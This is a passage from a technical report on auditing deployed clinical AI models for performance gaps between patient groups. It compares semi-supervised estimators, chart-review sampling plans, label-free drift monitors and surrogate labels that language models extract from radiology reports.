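2. Using only the labelled patients in that group, fit a regression that predicts *Y* from the score, the flag and, if useful, other recorded facts such as age or insurance.
3. Use the regression to give each unlabelled patient in the group a probability *m* of having the condition.
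4. Put *m* in place of the missing *Y*, so that TPR*ₐ* = Σ(*D* × *m*) / Σ*m*, summing over the group's unlabelled patients.
5. Do the same for the other group and subtract.

The regression may have the wrong shape, but including the flag protects the estimate. Apart from a small penalty that stabilizes the fit, fitting the regression makes two sums equal zero among the labelled patients:

Σ(*Y* − *m*) = 0 and Σ*D*(*Y* − *m*) = 0.

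The first equation means that the regression predicts the right total number of cases among the labelled patients, and the second that it predicts the right number among those who were flagged. The true positive rate depends only on these two totals. If the labelled patients are a random sample, the totals will also be about right for the unlabelled patients, even if the regression predicts individual patients badly. Including the score in the regression also protects measures that use the score directly in the same way, such as the average squared error of the predicted risks.

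In the example, a regression that used neither the score nor the flag would give every patient an 11% chance of having the condition. The estimated true positive rate would then be 20%, which is just the share of patients flagged. A regression that used only the flag would give flagged patients a 35% chance and unflagged patients a 5% chance, and the estimated true positive rate would be 64%. That estimate would be right on average over many samples, but it would not correct for the extra high-scoring patients in this sample.

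### How much precision the unlabelled records add

Gao and Gronsbell tried Infairness in two audits of real data.

| | Depression, from hospital discharge summaries | Enlarged heart, from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled patients | 872 | 500 |
| Unlabelled patients | 28,766 | 64,740 |
| Groups compared | White and non-White | Women and men |
| Cut in variance, gap in true positive rates | At least 43.5% | 61% |
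| Cut in variance, gap in false positive rates | At least 43.5% | 49% |

The last figure is calculated from the reported efficiency ratio of 1.97, although the paper prints 56.3%. Cutting variance by 43.5% makes a confidence interval about 25% narrower, so the 872 labels in the depression audit gave about as much precision as 1,540 labels used alone. That audit found no significant gap. In the X-ray audit, the Infairness estimates suggested a gap in true positive rates between women and men.

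Hospitals should not expect the same gain everywhere. When the regression is correct and unlabelled records are plentiful, the variance formulas in the paper imply that

share of variance removed = Σ*w* × *m* / Σ*w*,

where the sums run over patients who have the condition. The weight *w* is (1 − TPR)² for flagged cases and TPR² for missed ones. The share removed is therefore a weighted average of the risk that the regression assigns to true cases. It is high when the regression can recognize them, and low when even true cases look unlikely to have the condition.

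For Group 2 in the invented example, unlabelled records reduce the variance by only 19%, because the regression gives the missed cases a risk of just 5%. The reduction is smaller for rare conditions. If the true positive rate is 70%, and the regression gives flagged cases an average risk of 20% and missed cases 2%, unlabelled records would reduce the variance by only about 7%. A hospital monitoring a rare disease in a small group would therefore need almost as many labels as it would without the unlabelled records.

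Infairness also needs enough labels in each group. When Gao and Gronsbell simulated an audit with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Intervals based on the labels alone did no better. The method currently compares only two groups at a time.

### SSME: estimates from 20 labels

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduces semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), a method designed to work with far fewer labels. SSME uses the scores from several models that predict the same outcome. It treats all the scores as a mixture from two populations, patients with the condition and patients without it, and estimates how scores are distributed in each.

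A procedure called expectation-maximization fits the mixture by alternating between two steps. In the first, the program estimates each unlabelled patient's probability of having the condition:

P(*y* = 1 | *s*) = P(*s* | *y* = 1)P(*y* = 1) / [P(*s* | *y* = 1)P(*y* = 1) + P(*s* | *y* = 0)P(*y* = 0)],

where *s* is the patient's set of scores. For example, if 10% of patients have the condition and a certain set of scores is four times as common among them as among other patients, the probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) = 31%. In the second step, the program counts that patient as 0.31 of a case and 0.69 of a non-case and redraws the two distributions. Labelled patients keep their true labels throughout. After 1,000 rounds, the program draws labels at random from the final probabilities, calculates the performance measure, and averages the results of 500 such draws.

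Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on subgroups in MIMIC-IV, using 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled emergency department visits. The models predicted death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Compared with using labels alone, SSME reduced average error by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

Those ratios are large partly because 20 labels are so few. Only 6% of visits had the outcome, so a typical sample contained one or two cases. Some groups had no labelled patients, and the labels-only method used the overall result for them. Across the paper's tests, SSME's overall advantage fell from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 3.0 times with 50 and 1.6 times with 100. The subgroup errors are averaged across four measures (accuracy, AUC, area under the precision-recall curve and calibration error), none of which is the true positive rate.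 They are errors in estimating each group's own performance, so they do not show how accurately SSME estimates the gap between groups.

More labels may not remove SSME's error. On a chemistry task, predicting whether a molecule blocks a coronavirus, SSME's accuracy estimate was off by about 2.3 points with 20 labels and 2.4 with 100. Over the same range, the error of an estimate using only the labels fell from 6.1 points to 2.0.

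A hospital usually runs one model per task, but the MIMIC-IV test used nine. With 20 labels, SSME's estimates of accuracy for the whole population were off by an average of 0.7 points when it used all nine models together and 1.7 points when it used one at a time. A hospital could train extra models for this, but that would add work.

### What a shared relation between score and label hides

SSME fits one relation between scores and labels for the whole population. To evaluate a subgroup, it applies that relation to the subgroup's scores. The relation does not include group membership, so two patients with the same scores have the same estimated chance of having the condition, even if they belong to different groups.

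That is a serious weakness in a fairness audit, which has to test whether the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. Suppose patients in Group 2 with a predicted risk of 5% really have a risk of 10%, while all the model's other predictions are correct.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged patients | 600 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 30 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Missed cases estimated from the shared rate of 7.9% | 47 | 63 |
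| True positive rate | 80% | 43% |
| Estimated true positive rate | 72% | 49% |

The estimated gap is 23 points instead of 37. The calibration gap disappears because the estimate gives unflagged patients in both groups a risk of 7.9%. An auditor would conclude that the model slightly underestimates risk for everyone, when it underestimates risk only in Group 2.

Scores from several models may partly reveal which group a patient belongs to, and so reduce this error. Shanmugam and colleagues checked their subgroup estimates against true labels, so their results already include any such error in MIMIC-IV. But a hospital cannot assume that scores mean the same thing in each of its groups, because that is what it is trying to check. For an audit, it is safer to fit a separate relation in each group, as Infairness does.

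### Beta calibration

Ji and colleagues' method, beta calibration, is a compromise between one shared relation and entirely separate ones. It converts each score *s* into a corrected risk:

corrected risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c* − *a* log *s* + *b* log(1 − *s*))).

Each group has its own *a*, *b* and *c*, but the method assumes that these values come from a common distribution. A group's curve therefore stays close to the other groups' curves unless the group has many labels.

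Ji and colleagues ran their tests on six non-medical datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. With 200 labels, the average error in the estimated gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 10.0 points to 1.9 for one reoffending model. In Shanmugam and colleagues' subgroup test, beta calibration reduced errors by a factor of 3.0 for sex, 2.4 for race and 2.2 for age. It was nearly as good as SSME for race and age, and it used only one model's scores at a time.

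But beta calibration's curve can have the wrong shape, and the method lacks Infairness's protection against this. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bias can persist and that their intervals tended to be too narrow as labels increased. Gao and Gronsbell simulated a score that worked differently for different kinds of patients within one group. With 400 labels, beta calibration's 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, they contained it less than 40% of the time because they had narrowed around the wrong value. The method also greatly underestimated the gap, so an auditor would have been confident that the model was fairer than it was.

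### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from a model's own predictions and uses the labelled cases to correct them. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

estimate = mean prediction among unlabelled patients + mean of (*Y* − prediction) among labelled patients.

If a model predicts an average risk of 8%, and reviewed patients have the condition 3 percentage points more often than it predicted, the corrected estimate is 11%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this correction, which works even if the model's predictions are poor.

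However, poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. When only a small share of patients have labels, the basic formula improves on labels alone only if 2Cov(*Y*, *f*) > Var(*f*), where *f* is the prediction. A model that predicts twice every patient's true risk gives no improvement, and one that multiplies the true risk by a larger constant makes the estimate less precise.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, solve this by multiplying the correction by a weight ω, which they estimate from the data. They also extend the method to true positive rates, false positive rates and the AUC:

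estimate = TPR from labels + ω × (TPR predicted for all patients − TPR predicted for labelled patients).

In the example with 200 reviews, the labels alone give a true positive rate of 64%. The model's predicted risks imply a rate of 60% among all 10,000 patients and 64% among those reviewed. With ω equal to 1, the estimate is 60%, the same as before. In large samples, the best ω makes the estimate at least as precise as one from labels alone. For the model that doubles every risk, the best ω for estimating an average is about one half.

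The model must not have been trained on the patients in the audit. If it was, its errors on the labelled patients would be unusually small, which would make the correction too small. Song and colleagues found that reusing training data on house prices gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. A hospital that retrains its model on reviewed charts therefore needs new charts for the next audit. Infairness has the same requirement.

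### Why naturally arriving labels are not enough

In their standard forms, all four methods assume that the labelled patients are a random sample. Labels that arrive in routine care cost nothing extra, but the patients who have them may not be a random sample. In the earlier example, the hospital had labels by day 90 for 95% of flagged and 60% of unflagged patients in Group A, and for 70% of flagged and 20% of unflagged patients in Group B.

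| Estimate of the true positive rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80% | 70% |
| Labels alone | 86% | 89% |
| Infairness, averaging over unlabelled patients | 33% | 47% |
| The same regression, averaging over all patients | 80% | 70% |

Infairness does much worse here than using the labels alone, and it still ranks the groups in the wrong order. Its regression correctly estimates that 35% of flagged and 3.75% of unflagged patients in Group B have the disease. But nearly all the patients without labels are unflagged, so averaging over them makes it look as if the model misses most cases. This would not matter if labelling were random, because the unlabelled patients would resemble everyone else.

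Averaging over all patients gives the right answer in this example only because a patient's chance of being labelled depended on nothing except group and flag. If doctors also tested patients who showed signs of illness that were not recorded, the regression itself would be wrong. When Song and colleagues hid some house prices in a way that depended on the prices, every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that used only labelled cases.

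Zou and colleagues relax the assumption with inverse-probability weighting. They give the example of patients in high-income areas, who may be more likely to have labels because they can get to appointments more easily. If the hospital does not choose who gets labelled, it has to estimate each patient's chance of having a label, so the problems with weighting late labels apply here too.

### Drawing charts at known rates

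A better solution is for the hospital to choose the patients itself. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that random samples are impractical in most fields, but hospitals have an advantage because the software can store a list of every patient it scored. A program can draw patients from that list at random, so the hospital knows each patient's exact chance of selection. Experts can review the selected patients' charts once the follow-up window has closed.

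The hospital does not have to review the same proportion of each group. Gao and Gronsbell note that Infairness remains valid if the hospital reviews a fixed number of randomly chosen patients in each group, because the method analyzes each group separately. The hospital can therefore oversample a small group and compare the groups without weights. It needs weights only to calculate a figure for the whole population.

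Suppose the hospital can afford 400 reviews for Groups 1 and 2 of the invented model, and Group 2 makes up 10% of patients. The true positive rates are 80% and 60%, and the condition affects 15% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 2. With labels alone, the variance of the measured gap is

*V*₁/*n*₁ + *V*₂/*n*₂, where *V* = TPR × (1 − TPR) / *p*,

Here *n* is the number of reviews in each group, *p* is the share of the group with the condition, *V*₁ is 1.07 and *V*₂ is 2.4. The variance is smallest when *n*₂/*n*₁ = √(*V*₂/*V*₁) = 1.5, which means 160 reviews in Group 1 and 240 in Group 2. This ratio does not depend on the sizes of the two groups.

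| Plan | Group 1: reviews (expected cases) | Group 2: reviews (expected cases) | 95% margin of error, labels alone | 95% margin of error, with unlabelled records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to group size | 360 (54) | 40 (4) | ±49 points | ±44 points |
| Equal numbers | 200 (30) | 200 (20) | ±26 points | ±24 points |
| Best split | 160 (24) | 240 (24) | ±25 points | ±23 points |

Switching from the proportional plan to equal numbers nearly halves the margin of error, a far larger improvement than the unlabelled records provide. The best split is only slightly better, and it depends on true positive rates that a hospital does not know in advance, so equal numbers are a sensible default.

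Even the best plan has a margin of error larger than the 20-point gap. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the hospital would need about 1,100 reviews if it also used the unlabelled records, or 1,300 if it did not. A single round of 400 reviews could reliably detect only a much larger gap.

### Choosing charts by score

A hospital can also vary the review rate within a group. Reviewing mainly flagged patients is the wrong plan for measuring the true positive rate, even though they are more likely to have the condition, because most of the uncertainty comes from missed cases, which are all among unflagged patients. If the hospital split 200 reviews in Group 2 evenly between flagged and unflagged patients, the standard error of the group's true positive rate would be 11.0 points, compared with 9.9 points for a random sample of the whole group. Reviewing mainly flagged patients is the better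 plan for measuring positive predictive value, which depends only on them.

Scores can show where missed cases are most likely to be. Suppose a finer score divides Group 2's unflagged patients into two bands. One contains 20% of the group's patients, with a risk of 15%, and the other contains 60%, with a risk of 1.7%. With 240 reviews in a group of 2,000 patients, the best plan for estimating the true positive rate is as follows.

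| Predicted risk | Patients | Reviews | Chance of review | Weight of each reviewed patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 19 | 19% | 5 |
| 20% | 300 | 47 | 16% | 6 |
| 15% | 400 | 84 | 21% | 5 |
| 1.7% | 1,200 | 90 | 7.5% | 13 |

This plan cuts the variance by 37% compared with using only the labels from a simple random sample. With the finer scores, a random sample combined with unlabelled records would cut it by 23%.

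Unequal review rates also carry a risk, because weighted estimates can become highly unstable when some patients have a very small chance of selection (*Biased-sample empirical likelihood weighting*, 2021). In this plan, the reviewers would expect to find only one or two cases in the lowest band, each counted as 13. One extra case there would lower the estimated true positive rate from 60% to about 56%. If the hospital reviewed only 1% of that band, each case would count as 100. Setting a minimum review rate for every band keeps a single chart from having that much influence.

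The hospital does not have to set every rate at the start. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers designs in which investigators collect labels in waves. For example, the hospital could use a first wave of 100 reviews to learn which bands contain the missed cases, then set the rates for the other 300. It has to record those rates and use an analysis that accounts for how earlier results influenced them.

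### What chart review cannot fix

Some of the chosen charts will not show the outcome, because the patient went elsewhere for care or never had the test. Replacing these charts with ones that are easier to label would undo the random selection and distort the sample most in the group with the least complete records. The hospital should count these patients as missing, report how many there are in each group, and calculate bounds for the gap between groups. For some of these patients, it may be able to obtain outside records or offer the test.

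The reviews also have to be recent. Applying last year's relation between score and label to this year's patients assumes that no concept drift has occurred. If the risk among Group 2's unflagged patients rose from 5% to 10%, the old relation would still give a true positive rate of 60%, although the real rate had fallen to 43%. Regular random reviews would reveal the change and could supply new cases for a sequential test. That test requires label delays to be unrelated to the outcome, which holds if each month's reviews take about the same time whatever the experts find.

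## What can be monitored before any labels arrive?

On the day of a prediction, a hospital has the model's inputs, its score and a record of whether staff got an alert. It can compare all three across patient groups within weeks, long before outcomes or chart reviews are ready. It can also run other models on the same patients, or quickly extract a substitute label from a radiologist's report. Most of these early signals can reveal a change for one group, but not whether the model now serves that group worse.

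### Shifts in inputs and scores

The simplest check compares recent inputs or scores with those from a baseline period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide the scores into bands and calculate

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

adding up over the bands. PSI is 0 if nothing has changed, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as a significant shift.

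The hospital has to calculate PSI for each group. Suppose Group 2 makes up 10% of the invented model's patients, and its scores rise while Group 1's stay the same.

| Predicted risk | Group 2, before | Group 2, after | All patients, before | All patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 15% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 25% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| PSI | | 0.22 | | 0.002 |

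Group 2's PSI is above the usual threshold, but the figure for all patients is about a hundred times smaller and would worry nobody.

In a small group, though, PSI can be high by chance. With ten equal bands and 50 patients a month, it averages about 0.18 even if nothing has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, can instead miss real changes in a small group. With 50 patients, the difference must reach about 19 percentage points to be significant, while with 100,000 patients in each period, 0.6 points is enough. A hospital that uses one threshold for all its groups will therefore get too many alarms from some and too few from others.

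Score monitoring works best for technical faults. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a triage tool whose outputs a hospital tracks separately for one scanner. A week after a software update, the outputs had moved far enough from baseline to trigger an alarm. Staff paused the tool, fixed an error in how the software prepared images, and had it running normally again by week 10. If most patients in one group are scanned on that machine, a fault like this opens a gap between groups, and the hospital can detect the fault without labels.

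The hospital should chart missing inputs separately, because a model can rank patients lower when their laboratory results are missing, as happened in Siddappa and colleagues' simulation. The hospital can count missing results by patient group every day.

None of these measures can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) injected several kinds of drift into about 590,000 financial transactions. The combined monitors detected every drift that changed the inputs and none that changed only the outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) repeated the test on 1.37 million loans, and the outcome-only drift left every measure unchanged. The result should hold in medicine too, because none of the measures uses outcomes.

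Many shifts are also harmless. In the loan data, ordinary changes over 11 years raised the combined alarm to its highest level in the later periods. The same paper cites work by Eck and colleagues on supply-chain models, where every KS test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

### The share of each group flagged

The share of patients flagged is quick to measure because every patient counts towards it. In the earlier example of a hospital with 20,000 patients a year, the smaller group has about 167 patients a month. If the model flags 20% of them, one month's figure is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The same group has only 40 patients a year with the condition, so its true positive rate takes far longer to estimate.

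A sudden change in one group often points to a broken data feed, a new referral pattern or an altered threshold. It does not show whether patients are better or worse off. Suppose the share of Group 2 that the model flags rises from 20% to 24.4%. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Condition has become twice as common | False alarms have increased |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the condition | 20% | 10% |
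| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 49% | 25% |

Positive predictive value was 30% before the change. It has since either risen sharply or fallen, and the share flagged is the same in both cases.

### Performance inferred from the model's confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its scores show how many cases to expect, so a hospital can estimate the true positive rate without labels:

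inferred true positive rate = sum of flagged patients' scores / sum of all patients' scores.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients in a group, each with a predicted risk of 60%, and leaves 900 unflagged, each with a predicted risk of 5%. It should catch 60 cases and miss 45, so its inferred sensitivity is 60/105 = 0.57. If the real risk among the unflagged patients is 10% and the prediction for the flagged patients is correct, the model misses 90 cases and its real sensitivity is 60/150 = 0.40.

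| | Inferred from scores | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 60 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 45 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The estimate stays at 0.57 because the scores have not changed. If another group has the same scores and that group's scores are correct, the estimated gap between the groups is zero, although the real gap is 17 points. Like SSME, the method assumes that scores mean the same thing in both groups.

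The method does detect a change in the mix of patients. If 200 of the 900 unflagged patients move from a 5% risk to a 15% risk, and their scores rise to match, the expected number of missed cases grows from 45 to 65 and the inferred rate correctly falls to 0.48.

Neural networks that read images tend to be overconfident, so their confidence scores need adjusting before they can be used to estimate performance. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called MOVAL that does this. One of the adjustments it builds on, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. With *T* = 2, a two-way prediction made with 95% confidence drops to 81%. MOVAL chooses *T* so that average confidence matches accuracy on an older labelled set, then applies the same *T*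 to new, unlabelled images.

MOVAL mainly adds a separate *T* for each class, such as "disease" and "no disease". A single correction can get the overall average right while leaving the model too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one. Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks, most of which used test images acquired differently from the training images, and report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification. Likewise, a correction fitted to all patients will mostly suit the largest group, so a hospital should fit one to each group's past labels where it has enough of them.

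A model can also be confident about an image unlike any in its training data, which makes its accuracy harder to estimate. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) counts every image too far from the training data as an error and uses confidence only for the rest. This made the estimates significantly more accurate. In a fairness check, it could also exaggerate a gap between groups. If the training data contained few patients from one group, more of that group's images will count as errors, including those the model classified correctly.

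Adjustments based on old labels cannot correct for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes since those labels were collected. Solozobov calls this a circularity in the best-known open-source version, from the company NannyML, because its estimates depend on calibration, which concept drift destroys. The estimates then usually overstate the model's performance.

### Agreement among several models

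Another approach is to give the same scan to several independent models and see whether they agree. For a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of two disagreeing models is wrong, so

error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2 = share of disagreements + 2 × share where both are wrong.

If two models disagree on 12% of one group's scans, at least one of them must be wrong on 6% or more. But agreement sets no upper limit on errors, because both models can be wrong about the same patients.

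Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor of this kind at Stanford for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. They trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 head CT scans from a public dataset. For each new scan, the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the deployed model. It needs nothing from that model except its yes-or-no output, so it works with commercial products whose inner workings are secret.

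The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 45% of which showed a bleed. One of the models they monitored was a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 91% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 65% |

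Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but all five networks agreed with the commercial model on 138 of its 592 errors (23%). Most of these errors were missed bleeds. The paper's counts imply that the commercial model missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and that all five networks also missed 117 of them. These scans typically showed very faint bleeding.

Fang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if radiologists re-read the scans with the least agreement and corrected every error. Where the commercial model had reported a bleed, accuracy improved greatly with few unnecessary re-readings. Where it had reported none, the result depended on how common bleeds were. When 30% of patients had one, accuracy rose by a relative 3.4%, and radiologists would have unnecessarily re-read 1.1% of the scans that the model called negative. When 5% had one, accuracy rose by only 0.4%, and unnecessary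 re-readings made up 1.4% of those scans, so most re-readings would have been unnecessary. The monitor is therefore weakest at finding missed bleeds where bleeds are rare, and missed bleeds are the errors that lower a group's true positive rate.

The main results cover all patients together. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) write that performance differed by gender, age and race in subgroup analyses. They suspect that some groups were underrepresented in the training data, or that the training and test patients differed. The brief gives no figures, so a hospital cannot tell from it which groups the monitor serves worse, or by how much.

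Patients' characteristics can also affect agreement directly. In an analysis of 281 scans, brain volume and age were among the best predictors of full agreement on scans that the researchers classed as free of bleeding. A lower agreement rate among older patients might therefore mean that their scans are harder to read. A change over time within one age group would be more informative than a comparison between age groups. Fang and colleagues proposed tracking agreement over time in this way but did not test it.

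### Labels extracted from radiology reports

A radiologist's report is a convenient surrogate label for an imaging model, because the radiologist writes it anyway. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found through interviews that comparing AI results with reports by hand was a fairly common way to check a model. Language models can make this comparison for every scan. In an early attempt, *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024) applied Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, to reports from 8,966 lung scans and 14,637 head scans that commercial AI tools had already processed. One stated reason for the work was to monitor subgroups.

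A much larger study, *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026), covered 17 facilities and evaluated software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o classified each report as positive, negative or indeterminate. On 200 reports that doctors had also labelled, excluding the indeterminate ones, GPT-4o correctly labelled 100% of the positives and 92% of the negatives.

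The 92% figure is unreliable. The published error rates imply that about two-thirds of those test reports were positive, compared with 10.7% in the full study, so the figure is based on fewer than 80 negative reports. The real figure must have been higher. If GPT-4o had mislabelled 8% of all negative reports, most of the 3,279 scans it labelled positive would have had no clot, and the AI software could hardly have flagged 86.8% of them, as it did.

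| Patients | True positive rate against report labels | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 86.5–90.4% |
| Black | 85.9% | 84.4–87.5% |
| Hispanic | 83.6% | 76.3–89.3% |
| Emergency department | 87.3% | 85.8–88.8% |
| Outpatients | 83.7% | 78.5–88.6% |

These gaps are small, and errors in the labels could explain them. If GPT-4o wrongly marked a clot in four more of every 1,000 clot-free Black patients than White patients, that would produce the whole 2.6-point gap. A check on 200 reports is far too small to rule this out.

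The software also performed worse on older clots, catching only 65% of them, compared with 90% of acute ones. Older clots were more common among outpatients, which explains about half of the gap between outpatients and emergency patients. Similarly, *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025) found that a commercial brain-bleed detector's performance varied with the type, size and location of the bleed, as well as with patients' demographics.

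Mansuri and colleagues also excluded 9,812 of 40,490 scans (24%) because the report was noncommittal or described the image as poor. If one group has more such reports, its results come from a more selected set of patients. Radiologists had seen the AI's output before writing their reports. An alert may have led them to find a clot they would otherwise have overlooked, while a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed counts as a correct negative. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the software look better than it is.

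The accuracy of labels taken from head scan reports depends heavily on the choice of language model. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) had nine models label 29,766 reports from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the AI tool and the language models disagreed, and judged 236 (14%) too vague or incomplete to label. On the rest, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the best models, correctly labelled 85% of the positives and 72% of the negatives. These were difficult reports, so error rates would be lower on ordinary ones. Some models counted swelling on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

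The researchers then compared the AI tool's results with different sets of labels, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correlation was 0.52 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 with the majority vote of all nine models. The tool and the scans were the same, so a hospital that switches language models partway through a year could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the tool.

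Flanders and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Rohren and colleagues, which checked a language model's reading of the reports and found only one missed bleed. That check covered 200 scans, all flagged by the AI tool, so it cannot show how accurate the labels are for unflagged patients.

### How a surrogate creates or hides a gap

Healthy patients wrongly labelled as cases do the most damage when a condition is uncommon. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom had a disease, and a diagnostic model that made no mistakes. If the labelling program finds every case but mislabels 10% of healthy patients, there are 1,900 apparent cases and the perfect model flags only 1,000 of them. Its measured true positive rate is 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this result for a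 program that mislabels 5%, but the results section and the arithmetic both give 10%.)

When the model and the labelling program make their errors independently,

measured TPR = *w* × TPR + (1 − *w*) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the real true and false positive rates and *w* is the share of apparent cases that are real. The measured rate is an average of the two, and the more false labels a group has, the closer its measured rate comes to its false positive rate.

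Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have the condition, the false positive rate is 10%, and the labelling program finds every real case.

| | Real true positive rate | Healthy patients labelled as cases | Measured true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No real gap* | | | |
| Group A | 80% | 1% | 74% |
| Group B | 80% | 4% | 61% |
| *Real gap of 15 points* | | | |
| Group A | 80% | 4% | 61% |
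| Group B | 65% | 1% | 60% |

In the top half, different error rates create a 13-point gap between groups that the model serves equally well. In the bottom half, different error rates shrink a 15-point gap to 1 point.

Programs that label chest X-ray reports make more errors for some age groups than for others. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) tested four of these programs against labels from three radiologists. GPT-4 was right 92% to 94% of the time overall, but its error rate was highest, at 8.3%, for patients aged 60 to 80. The other three programs did worst for patients over 80, with an average error rate of 15.8%. If a medical AI is monitored using labels from any of these programs, an apparent performance gap between age groups could come from errors in the labels.

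The formula fails when the model and the surrogate tend to err on the same patients. In one example from Chavoshi and colleagues, 30% of patients have the disease, the model's real true positive rate is 80%, and the labelling program is right for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. The measured true positive rate is 82% if the model's and the program's errors overlap as much as possible, and 62% if they overlap as little as possible. When the software and the radiologist both miss faint bleeds, their errors overlap, which could hide poor performance in whichever group has more of these bleeds.

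### Checking a surrogate against later labels

A hospital can measure a surrogate's errors once true labels arrive for some of the same patients. It should measure them separately for flagged and unflagged patients, because the surrogate may be more reliable for one group than the other.

Mansuri and colleagues provide a rare example. They also studied clots found on scans ordered for other reasons. In 91 patients, the first report described a clot as present or possible, and a dedicated clot scan followed within 30 days.

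| AI result on the first scan | First report: clot present or possible | Clot confirmed on the later scan |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 42 (78%) |
| Not flagged | 37 | 19 (51%) |
| True positive rate | 54 of 91 = 59% | 42 of 61 = 69% |

Replacing the surrogate with the later scan raised the measured rate by 10 points, because the AI had not flagged most of the unconfirmed clots. These patients were not typical, since doctors had chosen them for another scan, and treatment may have dissolved some clots before the later scan. The study did not repeat the comparison by race, sex or age.

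To check fairness, the hospital would do the same in every group and use the results to correct the measured rate. Suppose Group B from the top half of the earlier table has 10,000 patients.

| | Patients | Share who prove to have the condition | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, surrogate positive | 836 | 96% | 800 |
| Flagged, surrogate negative | 864 | 0% | 0 |
| Unflagged, surrogate positive | 524 | 38% | 200 |
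| Unflagged, surrogate negative | 7,776 | 0% | 0 |

The surrogate alone gives a true positive rate of 61% (836 of 1,360). Correction raises it to 80% (800 of 1,000), which is the actual rate. Most of the false labels are in the third row, so true labels help most there. With true labels for 100 randomly chosen patients from that row, the corrected rate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, if the other rows were known exactly.

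The last row is harder to check. If 1% of those 7,776 patients had the condition, there would be 78 more missed cases and the true positive rate would be 74%. Testing 300 of them and finding no cases would show only that the share with the condition is probably below 1%.

The correction also relies on the surrogate's errors staying the same until the next check. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) allows for a surrogate whose relation to the true outcome varies between settings, by treating its error in a new setting as a random draw and widening the confidence interval accordingly. Suppose a group's corrected rate has a standard error of 3 points, and past corrections were typically off by 4 points when checked against the full set of labels. The combined standard error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so the margin of error grows from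 about 6 points to about 10. In simulations, the widened intervals contained the true value about as often as they should have, and they were only slightly too wide when the surrogate was already reliable.

### From a warning to a finding

A lasting change in any of these signals within one group justifies an investigation if it is larger than chance would produce. Which signal changed is also a clue to where to start.

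| Signal in one group | Where to start | Can it support a finding that the model performs worse for the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or scores shift | Missing data, new equipment, software updates | No |
| Share flagged changes | Alert threshold, referrals, how common the condition is | No |
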